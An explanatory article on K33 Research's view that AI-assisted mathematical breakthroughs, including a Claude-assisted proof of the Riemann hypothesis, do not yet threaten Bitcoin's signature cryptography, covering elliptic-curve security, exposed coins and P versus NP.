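# K33 Research's assessment that AI cannot yet break Bitcoin

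## How Bitcoin's signatures work and what breaking them would mean

Bitcoin is a digital currency that runs without a bank. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of one public ledger, the blockchain, which records every payment since 2009. They accept a new payment only if it carries a valid digital signature, a number that only the holder of a certain secret can produce and that anyone can check. Someone who could calculate other people's secrets could spend their coins, and the ledger would show the thefts as ordinary payments.

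In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and independent researchers checked the proof by computer. Some bitcoin owners began to worry about the mathematics behind their signatures. On 27 November analysts at K33, a research and brokerage firm, judged that the recent breakthroughs gave no evidence of a way to break Bitcoin's cryptography, according to The Block's *AI math breakthroughs revive Bitcoin security fears, but practical threat remains unproven* (2026). On 2 December US security agencies warned that AI companies had made mathematical discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Crypto Valley Journal's *NSA guidance deepens concern over quantum risk for Bitcoin* (2026) noted the next day that the agencies had named neither an algorithm nor Bitcoin.

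### One payment, from key to ledger

Suppose Ann wants to pay Ben one bitcoin. Her wallet software holds a private key, a very large secret number that it picked at random when she set it up. The software used the private key to compute a second number, the public key, which Ann can safely show to anyone.

The ledger stores coins as the unspent outputs of earlier payments rather than in accounts, and each output carries a locking script, a short condition that a spender has to meet (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*). The condition on Ann's coin amounts to "show a signature that matches this public key".

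To pay Ben, Ann's wallet writes a transaction that points to her old output and locks the coin to Ben's key. The wallet signs the transaction with her private key and broadcasts it. The transaction then waits in a public queue, the mempool, while computers on the network check the signature against Ann's public key, without needing her private key. A miner, one of the operators who compete to extend the ledger, gathers the transaction and many others into a block. A new block appears about every ten minutes on average, and once a few more blocks follow the one containing Ann's payment, nobody can in practice undo it.

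No one checks whether the person who signed was Ann. Owning bitcoin means knowing the private key, so a thief who knows it has the same powers as the owner. The Los Angeles Times' *Why a cybersecurity scare sent bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies down sharply* (2026) explained on 4 December that no one could reverse the transfers because no central authority governs Bitcoin.

Bitcoin uses two signature schemes. The original is ECDSA, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, and the Taproot upgrade added Schnorr signatures in November 2021. The difference matters little to whether AI can break Bitcoin, because both schemes use the same curve and both fail if someone can compute a private key from a public key.

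### The elliptic curve logarithm problem

Bitcoin's signatures use the curve secp256k1, which Certicom Research's *SEC 2* (2010) defines. Its equation is y² = x³ + 7. The coordinates x and y are whole numbers, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime number 256 binary digits long. A rule for "adding" two points on the curve always gives another point on the curve. The standard also specifies a shared starting point, G.

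A private key is a whole number k. The public key is the point Q that results from adding G to itself k times:

Q = kG

Given G and Q, find k. That task is the elliptic curve logarithm problem.

Computing Q from k is easy because a computer can repeatedly double G instead of adding it one copy at a time. For k = 100, adding one copy at a time would take 99 additions. Six doublings give 2G, 4G, 8G, 16G, 32G and 64G, and since 100 = 64 + 32 + 4, two more additions give 100G, for a total of eight steps. The difference grows enormously with k. For a number of 256 binary digits, 255 doublings and at most 255 additions are enough, which an ordinary phone can do in a fraction of a second.

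Nobody has published a comparable shortcut for finding k from Q. The multiples of G are scattered over the curve in no visible order, so you can't tell from Q whether k is large or small, or whether a guess was close.

Schnorr signatures show how a wallet can prove that it knows k without revealing it. The specification, by Wuille, Nick and Ruffing (2020), in *Schnorr Signatures for secp256k1*, goes roughly as follows, leaving out details of encoding. The wallet picks a fresh random number r and computes the point R = rG. It then feeds R, the public key Q and the transaction into a hash function, a procedure that reduces any data to a short fingerprint of fixed length, and reads the fingerprint as a number e. Finally it computes

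s = r + ek

again keeping only a remainder, this time after division by the number of points on the curve. The signature is the pair (R, s). Anyone can recompute e and test whether

sG = R + eQ.

A signature made with the private key k passes verification because sG = rG + ekG = R + eQ. The secret r masks k, so publishing s does not reveal k. Someone without k would have to find an s that satisfies the same equation. Wuille and colleagues note a proof that this is infeasible as long as the elliptic curve discrete logarithm problem is hard and the hash function behaves ideally. The known proofs for ECDSA need stronger assumptions.

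### How hard the problem is thought to be

Bitcoin's signatures rely on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that a problem takes too long to solve. Here, the problem is the elliptic curve logarithm. In its 2010 standard, Certicom Research wrote that solving it on a curve of the size Bitcoin uses "is believed to take" about 2^128 operations.

That number comes from the best general classical attack. A classical attack runs on ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problem by a known method, but nobody has built one. A general attack uses nothing about the curve except the ability to add points. General attacks look for coincidences among points, and the number of steps they need is roughly the square root of the number of points on the curve. The curve has about 2^256 points, so they need about 2^128 steps.

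Decades of work on the related problem in ordinary modular arithmetic produced faster attacks that exploit its structure. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (October 2026) reports that the best classical attacks on elliptic curves were still general methods that do not exploit such structure. This is why curves can use short keys. Certicom Research rates a 256-bit curve as strong as a 3,072-bit key in RSA, the older system based on multiplying large primes.

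2^128 is about 3.4 × 10^38. An attacker who could perform 10^21 curve operations every second would need 3.4 × 10^17 seconds to do that many, or about 11 billion years, which is not far short of the age of the universe. The assumed speed is generous, because it is comparable to the rate at which Bitcoin's entire mining network computes hashes, and a hash takes much less computation than a curve operation. Mining machines could not do this work, since their chips only compute hashes.

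On 6 December 2026, CryptoPotato's *Bitcoin Is Still Extremely Secure Despite Growing Quantum Fears, Elon Musk Agrees* (2026) reported a software developer's far larger estimate of 10^48 years at the same speed. That is the time needed to try every one of the roughly 10^77 possible private keys, which no competent attacker would do. The right measure of Bitcoin's security is the 2^128 operations the developer also mentioned. That number is still vast, but it reduces the margin by a factor of more than 10^38.

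The same 2^128 applies to general attacks on P-256, a different 256-bit curve that web certificates widely use but Bitcoin's signatures do not. cryptography.consulting's *How fast can you break an elliptic curve?* lists the same amount of work for both curves. But the designers of Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, chose it for a special structure that speeds up computation, while P-256's constants came from a procedure meant to look random. A new attack could in principle exploit a feature of one curve that the other lacks, so an attack on P-256 would not necessarily work on Bitcoin's signatures.

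### What cryptographers mean by a break

Cryptographers measure a system's strength in bits. A system has 128 bits of security if attacking it takes about 2^128 steps, and every extra bit doubles the work. Cook estimates in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (5 December 2026) that a brute-force attack at 128 bits would take enough energy to boil all the water on earth.

Cryptographers use the word "broken" relative to this scale, which misleads outsiders. They call a system broken if an attack takes fewer operations than the system was designed to withstand. If somebody found a way to compute private keys on secp256k1 in 2^120 operations, cryptographers would rightly call the curve broken, since the attack would take 1/256 of the operations the design calls for. The imaginary machine above would still need tens of millions of years to compute one key. Headlines rarely distinguish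 this kind of break from a practical one, which someone has the resources to run and which an attacker would need to move coins.

Theoretical results need similar care. An asymptotic result describes how an algorithm's running time grows as its inputs get larger, but it doesn't necessarily show how long the algorithm takes at the sizes in use. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/2) steps on an n-bit curve, and a new one takes 2^(100√n). The new method is far faster for very large n, but it is slower for any curve under 40,000 bits. At n = 256, the old method takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^1600.

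Papers with asymptotic claims about elliptic curves appeared in the autumn of 2026, and posts on social media claimed that ECDSA had been broken. In *「ECDSA が破られた」は本当か* (30 November), Satoru Kanno (菅野) worked through one of the papers and found no reason in it to lower the estimate of about 128 bits of security for P-256.

The estimate covers only published attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December, eight days after K33's judgement, that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and would not publish the methods. It is not public whether any of these weaknesses affect secp256k1, so 2^128 is now best read as an upper limit on the computation an attack would need, with more doubt than in November about whether an easier attack exists.

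The two companies also said that the findings do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but is designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Two of the standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, are lattice-based, which means they rely on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Hash-based signatures, another post-quantum family, depend only on a hash function for their security, but they are larger. Bitcoin's standard signatures use neither family.

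### Mining rests on something else

Bitcoin's other main piece of cryptography is the hash function SHA-256. To add a block, a miner must find a number that, when hashed together with the block's contents, gives a result below a set threshold. Miners know no better way to do this than trial and error, and the computing this takes makes the ledger's history very expensive to rewrite.

A thief with a fast solution to the elliptic curve logarithm problem could compute private keys and spend other people's coins, but could not create coins beyond the fixed schedule or replace old blocks without redoing the mining work. The strength of SHA-256 and the computing power of the mining network offer little protection against forged signatures. Mining protects the order of the ledger, and miners would process a payment with a forged signature like any other.

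The two parts are connected in a couple of ways. Schnorr signatures use SHA-256 to compute the number e. More important for owners, many Bitcoin addresses contain a hash of the public key instead of the key itself, which hides the key until its owner spends.

### Thefts that leave the mathematics intact

People often steal bitcoin, but so far they have done it without solving the elliptic curve logarithm problem. In July 2026 thieves began emptying wallets made with Coldcard, a small device that stores private keys offline. Jacobs (2026) reports in *A Coldcard firmware flaw let hackers drain $70 million in Bitcoin* that an error dating from March 2021 had switched the devices from a hardware source of randomness to a predictable software substitute. The resulting keys looked random, but an outsider could narrow down the possibilities and guess them. By early August the research firm Galaxy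 had counted 1,367 BTC taken from 4,585 addresses. Crypto Valley Journal's *Coldcard vulnerability enables Bitcoin theft* reports that a suspected further wave would raise the total to about 1,816 BTC, and that the manufacturer acknowledged the flaw but did not confirm that it caused the thefts.

Anyone watching the ledger would have seen coins leave careful owners' wallets under valid signatures, just as they would after a mathematical break. But only keys from faulty devices were vulnerable, and owners could protect their coins by moving them to new, properly generated keys. If the curve itself were broken, a new, perfectly random key would be no safer than an old one once its public key became visible.

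Most people buy and store coins through exchanges, companies whose customers usually hold no private key, only a claim on the company. An intruder can trick the staff who approve transfers, or take over the software that prepares them, so that the exchange's own keys sign the fraudulent transfer. Centrum.cz's *Kryptoměny mají být bezpečné. Jak je tedy možné, že hackeři kradou miliardy?* cites the analytics firm Chainalysis, which counted more than $2.17 billion stolen from cryptocurrency services in the first half of 2025. An attack on the exchange Bybit accounted for much of that sum and involved no broken cryptography.

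### Which coins have exposed public keys

An attacker who can solve Q = kG for k still needs to know the public key Q, which for most coins is not yet visible on the blockchain. A public key that is already visible there is called exposed, which can happen in three main ways.

Many of Bitcoin's earliest payments used a format called pay-to-public-key (P2PK), which records the recipient's public key directly in the ledger. About 1.7 million BTC remain in P2PK outputs, including roughly 1.1 million that analysts attribute to Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, who has not been reliably heard from since 2011. Taproot, the newest standard format, also exposes the key, which Babbush and colleagues call a step backwards in security. The formats introduced between P2PK and Taproot record only a hash of the key. This hides the key until the first payment out of the address, which must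 reveal it so that the network can check the signature. If the owner keeps using the address, any bitcoin it holds is exposed. Reused addresses account for most of the exposed bitcoin.

Analysts counted the bitcoin whose public keys are visible to measure exposure to quantum computers, but the same test works just as well for a classical attack. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, published a count in the spring of 2026. Glassnode's *Measuring Bitcoin's Quantum-Exposed Supply* followed in May, and *Quantum Horizon* (2026) in June. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) reports a round number that an advisory board to the exchange Coinbase gave that month. During the December scare, Bloomberg's *Bitcoin's Quantum Reckoning Poses Risk to a Third of Its Supply* gave a newer Glassnode figure, and Freedom Bunker's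 *Satoshi's $87 Billion Problem* (2026) gave one from the broker Compass Point.

| Count | Date | Exposed, million BTC | Parts, million BTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | April 2026 | about 6.9 | 1.7 in P2PK; the rest mostly reused addresses |
| Glassnode | May 2026 | 6.04 | 1.92 through the output format, 4.12 through reuse |
| *Quantum Horizon* | June 2026 | about 6.0 | 2.3 dormant, 3.7 that owners can still move |
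| Coinbase's board, in The Block | June 2026 | about 7 | none given |
| Glassnode, in Bloomberg | 3 December 2026 | 7.2 | none given |
| Compass Point, in Freedom Bunker | December 2026 | 6.9 | 5.0 reused, 1.7 in P2PK, 0.2 in Taproot |

The counts agree closely on coins whose format reveals the public key. COIN360 splits Glassnode's 1.92 million into 1.1 million linked to Satoshi, 620,000 other early coins and 200,000 in Taproot, which almost exactly matches Compass Point's figures. Nearly all the disagreement is over coins in reused addresses, with 4.1 million in Glassnode's May count and 5.0 million in Compass Point's. Some of that gap probably reflects method. Babbush and colleagues, for instance, assume that once the script behind a hashed address is public, all the coins in it are open to theft, though they admit this will sometimes be wrong. Some of the gap may reflect real changes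 between counts, because exchanges alone held about 1.6 million of Glassnode's reused-address coins and can quickly change how they use addresses. The counts are only precise enough to say that about a third of all bitcoin is exposed.

Owners can still protect exposed coins by moving them to new addresses. An exchange can do this at any time, and on 3 December some wallets that had been inactive for over a decade began moving coins to new addresses. The 2.3 million dormant coins are harder to protect because there may be nobody left who can move them.

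The other two-thirds, whose public keys are hidden behind a hash, are safe only against a slow attacker. Every payment reveals its public key to the network while it waits for a block, typically for some minutes but for much longer at busy times. Someone who could compute the private key within that wait could try to get a competing payment into a block first. An attack that took months per key would threaten only the coins whose public keys were already exposed.

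## What K33 concluded and the Riemann proof that prompted it

K33 is a small Norwegian company that trades cryptocurrencies for clients and sells research about them. It is based in Oslo and listed on the stock market in Stockholm. According to K33's *About us*, the research arm began in 2018 as part of a firm named Arcane Crypto, and the brokerage came from an acquisition two years later. The group had eight full-time employees at the end of June 2026, according to K33's *Quarterly Report Q2 2026* (2026).

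K33 does better when bitcoin does. At the end of June it had an interest in about 167.5 BTC, then worth some $9.8 million, through its own holdings and a 46% stake in Sixty Six Capital. Bitcoin's fall accounted for about 14 million of the 19.6 million kronor that K33 lost that quarter. K33 has also leaned optimistic in its research. In December 2025 it expected bitcoin to recover strongly in 2026, but the price fell in each of the next two quarters. This is a reason to check the steps of K33's argument about cryptography rather than trust it, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

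### The note of 27 November

K33 charges $300 a month for full access to its research, so most people learned of the note through the press. The Block quoted several of the analysts' sentences, and its account makes the order of the argument clear.

The analysts thought AI's progress in mathematics was a good reason to examine Bitcoin's cryptography more closely. They wrote that the Riemann proof had "naturally" revived fears about the mathematics underlying that cryptography, but the proof does not provide a method of attack. They also discussed P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, and argued that neither answer would settle whether Bitcoin is safe. They concluded that "recent mathematical breakthroughs do not establish that Bitcoin's cryptography has been compromised".

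That last sentence is K33's own wording. The point about the Riemann proof has been published only in paraphrase. The Block's phrasing leaves it unclear whether the analysts or the reporter made it, but BTC-ECHO, a German news site, attributes it to K33.

The Turkish article *Yapay zeka Bitcoin'i kırabilir mi?* attributes a stronger claim to K33, that Bitcoin's defences are as solid as on the first day, and the news site Decrypt paraphrased the firm in much the same way. The sentences quoted from K33 don't go that far. K33 could write that nobody had shown a compromise by looking at what was public on 27 November, but to write that the defences were as sound as at launch, it would have had to rule out unpublished discoveries. The difference mattered within a week, when US officials and technology companies issued warnings after a series of AI-assisted discoveries, some of them still secret,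 as Bloomberg's *Crypto crisis deepens as Bitcoin fails to offer refuge* reported.

The quoted conclusion is modest and depends mostly on the step about the Riemann proof. Checking that step requires a rough idea of what the Riemann hypothesis is.

### What the Riemann hypothesis is about

Prime numbers are whole numbers above 1 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves, such as 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. The gaps between them are irregular, but on average primes thin out smoothly as numbers get larger. Near a large number x, about one number in every ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up this density over the numbers up to x gives an estimate, written Li(x), of how many of them are prime. For one million, the estimate is about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498.

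The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about how big that miss can get. If π(x) stands for the true count, the hypothesis is equivalent to

|Li(x) − π(x)| ≤ x^(1/2 + o(1))

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as x grows. In other words, the miss never grows much faster than the square root of x, and the estimate gets roughly the first half of the digits right.

Bernhard Riemann put it differently in 1859. He studied the zeta function, which begins as an infinite sum:

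ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The sum also equals a product with one factor for each prime, which is why the function can be used to study primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part and correspond to points on a plane. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann thought it very probable that all those other zeros have a real part of 1/2, which would put them on one vertical line.

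The two versions are connected because each of these zeros adds a ripple to the count of primes, and zeros further to the right add bigger ripples. If a zero had real part 0.9, the estimate would sometimes be off by around x^0.9. For a hundred-digit x, that error would be about ninety digits long instead of fifty.

Mathematicians had plenty of evidence for the hypothesis before anyone proved it. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018), a post on the blog Gödel's Lost Letter and P=NP, recounts that Xavier Gourdon had checked the first ten trillion zeros by 2004 and found all of them on the critical line. But checking cases can mislead. The Mertens conjecture, an 1885 claim that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis, holds for every number up to 10^14, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985. Some very good mathematicians, including John Littlewood, thought Riemann was wrong.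 In 2018, nobody could even rule out a zero with real part 0.9999999.

### How Alpöge and Claude proved it

In the summer of 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but in the process it improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that lie on the critical line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described the work on 10 August.

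Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the company, began the work that led to the full proof on 6 October, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). The decisive combination of methods came on 15 November, and a day later he and Claude had also proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis. It extends the claim to a wider family of functions, including ones that track how primes are distributed among sequences such as the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9. Alpöge published a four-page note on his website on 20 November, along with the proof as computer code.

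Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting that mirrors the whole numbers. Stepanov's method uses derivatives, which polynomials have, but a whole number such as 7 has no derivative in the ordinary sense. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explained on the day of the announcement that Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. The transformations are theta lifts, which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. International Business Times' *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reported that Claude suggested making the chain as long as the square root of a quantity X in the argument.

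Alpöge chose the direction, and Claude supplied much of the mathematics, increasingly so as the work went on. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He also admitted that he had not mastered some of the areas the proof uses. He took his description of those parts from a machine-written summary and said it might make no sense. He did not identify the version of Claude in his note.

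### Checking 17 million lines

Nobody has read the whole proof, which runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge published it in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step against the rules of logic. He held back a machine-generated written draft of more than 250,000 pages because he considered it unreadable.

Lean checks whether an argument proves a given formal statement, but not whether that statement is the Riemann hypothesis or an easier one under the same name. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported the year before that David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had added a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Alpöge's code proves their version, so he could not choose an easier one.

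One reviewer, Sutherland, compiled all 175,187 files without an error, according to HeadTopics. Sutherland then ran the proof through checkers that others had written independently of Lean. One accepted it in under 28 minutes and another in just over three. A third stopped at five files that exceeded its computation limit, but passed them once Sutherland raised the limit. Sutherland also looked for hidden assumptions and found only the three axioms that Lean users normally accept. This check was needed because a proof that assumes the hypothesis would pass any checker.

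On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that both the statement and the proof were correct. Two of the checkers they used have been formally proven unable to accept a false argument, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The reviewers also worked from an inert copy of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not have affected the checks. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) noted that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

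Alpöge and Claude had already proved the hypothesis when K33's note came out six days later, but The Block still called the proof proposed and BTC-ECHO called it possible. Experts have yet to turn the code into an argument people can follow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute will wait at least two years after a qualifying publication before considering whether to award its million-dollar prize.

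### Why the proof gives no attack

This caution about the proof matters little for K33's argument, which works just as well if the proof is correct. An algorithm runs the same way whether or not anyone has proved the theorem behind it. Cryptographers could always assume the Riemann hypothesis without a proof, and some did.

Testing whether a number is prime is the standard example. The older system RSA needs two new primes for every key, so software has to recognise primes hundreds of digits long. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test. Roughly, to test an odd number n, it writes n − 1 as 2^s × d, where d is odd. It then picks a smaller number a, the base, and computes the remainder when a^d is divided by n. It repeatedly squares this result, keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. If n is prime, either the first remainder is 1 or one of the remainders before the exponent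 of a reaches n − 1 is equal to n − 1.

For n = 35, n − 1 = 2 × 17, so d is 17 and there is only one result to check. With base 2, 2^17 is 131,072, which leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 35. That is neither 1 nor 34, so 35 is not prime.

A composite number can pass the test for some bases, so one has to try several. Miller showed that if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, trying a fairly short list of bases is enough to detect every composite number. Eric Bach later shortened the list to the bases up to 2(ln n)², which is about a million bases for a number n of 1,024 binary digits.

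Hardly anyone runs the test that way. Michael Rabin showed, without assuming any unproved hypothesis, that at least three quarters of all bases reveal that a composite number is not prime. Trying 64 random bases, instead of a million, therefore leaves a chance of at most 1 in 2^128 that a composite number passes. In 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a fast test that is always right and also needs no unproved hypothesis, though it is slower in practice than Rabin's.

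So Alpöge and Claude's proof means that the guarantee that Miller's test is correct no longer depends on an unproven hypothesis. This is a gain for the theory, and International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* notes that many other conditional results became certain in the same way. But the test still takes exactly as many steps as it did on 19 November, and it doesn't find factors. The remainder of 32 shows that 35 is composite without revealing that it is 5 × 7, and RSA's security depends on the factors staying hidden.

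Bitcoin has even less to do with the Riemann hypothesis than RSA does. Its curve uses a fixed prime and a private key doesn't have to be prime, so a wallet doesn't need to search for primes.

An attacker needed the proof even less than the cryptographers did. Someone with a method for computing private keys that worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true could have run it before November and checked each answer by computing the public key from it. If the answer matched, they could have spent the coins without a proof of the hypothesis.

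Elliptic curves have their own version of the Riemann hypothesis, which provides a historical test of K33's point. For a curve over a prime p, it amounts to the statement that the number of points on the curve differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. Helmut Hasse proved this in the 1930s, long before Bitcoin existed, and his proof covers Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1. The exact number of points on that curve is also public, and wallets use it every time they make a signature. Neither the proof nor the exact count has given people a way to find k from Q = kG.

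### Where the techniques could lead

The methods used to prove a theorem can help with problems that the theorem itself does not address. Héctor Pasten, a mathematician at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, said that a correct and understood proof would complete a dictionary between branches of mathematics that so far had only partial connections. International Business Times quotes him comparing it to "something like a Rosetta Stone". With a better dictionary, mathematicians can translate a hard question into a field where it may be easier to answer.

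This has happened to elliptic curves before. In 1940 André Weil announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for all curves over finite number systems. The same work introduced the Weil pairing, which takes two points on a curve and produces a number in ordinary finite arithmetic. About fifty years later, Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone realised that on certain elliptic curves the pairing turns the logarithm problem into an easier one. Designers have avoided those curves for ordinary signatures ever since. The attack does not help against secp256k1, because there the pairing produces numbers far too large to work with.

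K33 is right that the proof is not an attack and that knowing the hypothesis is true doesn't lead to one. But that doesn't rule out something in the 17 million lines of new mathematics mattering to cryptography. Nobody is known to have found such a use, but people have had only a few weeks with the proof and can't yet read most of it. Half a century passed before Weil's pairing was used in an attack, and it would be rash to count on the same delay when AI systems can search for connections too.

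The speed of the work is also a stronger reason for concern than the theorem itself. Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in the summer but played a large part in proving it by mid-November. BTC-ECHO quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who worried that AI agents might find new mathematics sooner than expected and make impractical attacks practical. K33 grants some of that worry in its opening remark about closer attention, but its point about the Riemann proof does not address it.

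### Zakura's advice to leave Sapling

At least one technical team acted without waiting for evidence. In the week of K33's note, Zakura, which builds infrastructure for the digital currency Zcash, urged users to move their coins out of Sapling, an older part of the system. The Block reported that the team cited the Riemann proof and unsubstantiated rumours of progress in factoring, which means splitting a large number into its primes.

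The rumours had little evidence behind them. Alex Thorn, head of research at the investment firm Galaxy Digital, traced them through social media, according to CoinTurk's *Bitcoin söylentisi günler içinde büyüdü, kanıt ortaya konmadı*. The earliest post he found, from 15 November, five days before Alpöge's announcement, suggested that prices were falling because someone had secretly broken Bitcoin's signatures. On 21 November an anonymous account hinted that a fast factoring algorithm was close, citing a friend who had supposedly heard it from inside an AI laboratory. By 24 November the rumours included a secret proof that P equals NP. Nobody who passed these stories on claimed to have seen a proof.

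Some background on Zcash helps explain Zakura's reasons. Sapling is a shielded pool, a set of coins whose owners and amounts stay hidden. Since nobody can see the amounts, every payment carries a mathematical proof that it creates no money. Checking this proof involves a pairing derived from Weil's. Pairings are secure only if a logarithm problem in ordinary finite arithmetic is hard, and the best attacks on that problem are closely related to the best attacks on factoring. A large advance in factoring might therefore carry over to pairings. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis would not help with either, for the same reason it doesn't help against Bitcoin.

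A forger who broke the pairing could create coins inside Sapling undetected. Zcash keeps a public total of what enters and leaves the pool and does not let more come out than went in, so a forger could withdraw only as many coins as honest users had put there. The last honest users to leave would then have nothing left to withdraw. Moving early is a minor inconvenience compared with that loss, so it is a sensible precaution even against a small risk. Zakura acknowledged that "practical pairing breaks are highly speculative".

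The team also pointed out that neither Zcash's newer Ironwood pool nor its ordinary transparent transactions depend on factoring or pairings. The transparent transactions, whose design Zcash took from Bitcoin, use ECDSA signatures on secp256k1. Zakura's warning, the most cautious technical advice The Block reported that week, therefore did not apply to the kind of signature that protects bitcoin.

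## What P versus NP can and cannot say about Bitcoin's safety

K33 spent a good part of its note on P versus NP, a question computer scientists have been trying to settle since 1971. The November rumours included a secret proof that P equals NP, which would be more relevant to Bitcoin than the Riemann hypothesis is.

### From Sudoku to private keys

K33 explained P versus NP with a large Sudoku puzzle. Anyone can check a completed grid by reading through its rows, columns and boxes, but filling one in can take far longer. The Block quotes the analysts as saying that P "represents problems that can be solved efficiently", while NP covers problems whose proposed solutions people can verify efficiently.

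"Efficiently" here means in polynomial time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it never needs more steps than a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, where n is the length of the problem in bits. When the problem doubles in length, n³ grows eightfold. An exponential running time such as 2^n doubles with every added bit. The definition concerns how the work grows as problems get longer without limit, so the fact that a laptop can solve a newspaper Sudoku in an instant doesn't show that Sudoku grids of any size can be solved efficiently.

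Finding a Bitcoin private key is a problem in NP. Given a proposed key k for a public key Q, a phone can compute kG in about 500 steps and check whether the result is Q. Strictly, NP contains only yes-or-no questions, but these are enough to find a key. Asking whether k is at least 2^255 gives its first binary digit, and similar questions give the other 255. If P equals NP, some polynomial-time algorithm can answer all these questions and so find private keys, as K33 said.

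### Knuth's doubts about a proof

K33 did not think a proof that P equals NP would necessarily help a thief. The proof might not show how to build the necessary algorithm, and the algorithm might be too slow to use. The analysts cited Donald Knuth, who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, on this point.

In InformIT's 2014 *Twenty Questions for Donald Knuth*, Knuth says he believes that P equals NP, meaning that for some whole number M an algorithm can solve every n-bit problem in NP in n^M steps. His reason is that M could be enormous, which allows so many possible algorithms that he finds it hard to believe they all fail. But he expects that any proof "will almost surely be nonconstructive", showing that an algorithm exists without producing one. He suspects that nobody will ever know M, or even an upper limit for it.

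The example that swayed Knuth comes from the theory of networks. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved that many properties of networks have a finite list of forbidden patterns, and that a network has the property exactly when it contains none of them. The list has two patterns for networks that can be drawn on a flat sheet without crossing lines. For networks that can be drawn that way on the surface of a doughnut, researchers have found more than 17,000 patterns and don't know whether the list is complete. Checking a network against a finite list takes polynomial time, so a fast test exists for every such property, but nobody can write that test down without the full list.

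Knuth's argument needs one correction, because in 1973 Leonid Levin described a procedure that runs in polynomial time if P equals NP. Given a public key, it would run all possible programs side by side, with more time for the shorter ones, and check each number k they print by computing kG and comparing the result with the public key. If any program can find private keys in polynomial time, so can Levin's procedure. A proof of P = NP would therefore leave people with a known algorithm even if the proof itself didn't supply one. That algorithm would still be useless in practice, because its running time doubles with each additional bit in the length of the program it has to find. For a program of only 1,000 bits, about as long as a text message, the slowdown is a factor of 2^1000.

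So speed matters more than whether a proof is constructive. Since 256 is 2^8, the arithmetic for Bitcoin's keys is simple:

| Steps needed | 256-bit key | 512-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| n³ | 2^24, about 17 million | 2^27, about 134 million |
| n^16 | 2^128 | 2^144 |
| 2^(n/2), the best general attack known | 2^128 | 2^256 |

An algorithm that took n³ simple steps would find a private key in less than a second on a laptop. One that took n^16 steps would also run in polynomial time, but at Bitcoin's key size it would be no faster than the known attack. A large constant factor can have the same effect, since an algorithm that took 2^104 × n³ steps would also need 2^128 steps at that key size. On 3 December, the day after the US agencies' warning, Knodel (2026) made the general point in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even if P = NP, the effect on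 cryptography would depend on how efficiently people could solve the problems in practice.

A slow algorithm would be little reassurance, though. Bitcoin's developers could no longer rely on longer keys to restore its safety margin, because doubling the key length squares the work of today's best attack but would multiply the work of an n^16 algorithm by only 65,536. People also often find faster algorithms once they know that a polynomial one exists. The running time of Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena's test for primes first grew as roughly the twelfth power of the number's length, and within a few years other mathematicians had reduced that to roughly the sixth. A similar improvement from n^16 to n^8 would reduce the work for a 256-bit key from 2^128 steps to 2^64.

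### The more likely answer

Few of Knuth's colleagues share his belief that P equals NP. *AI, kvantové počítače a budúcnosť krypta* (Forgacs, 2026) cites a 2019 poll in which 88% of the researchers who replied, and 99% of the experts among them, thought P does not equal NP.

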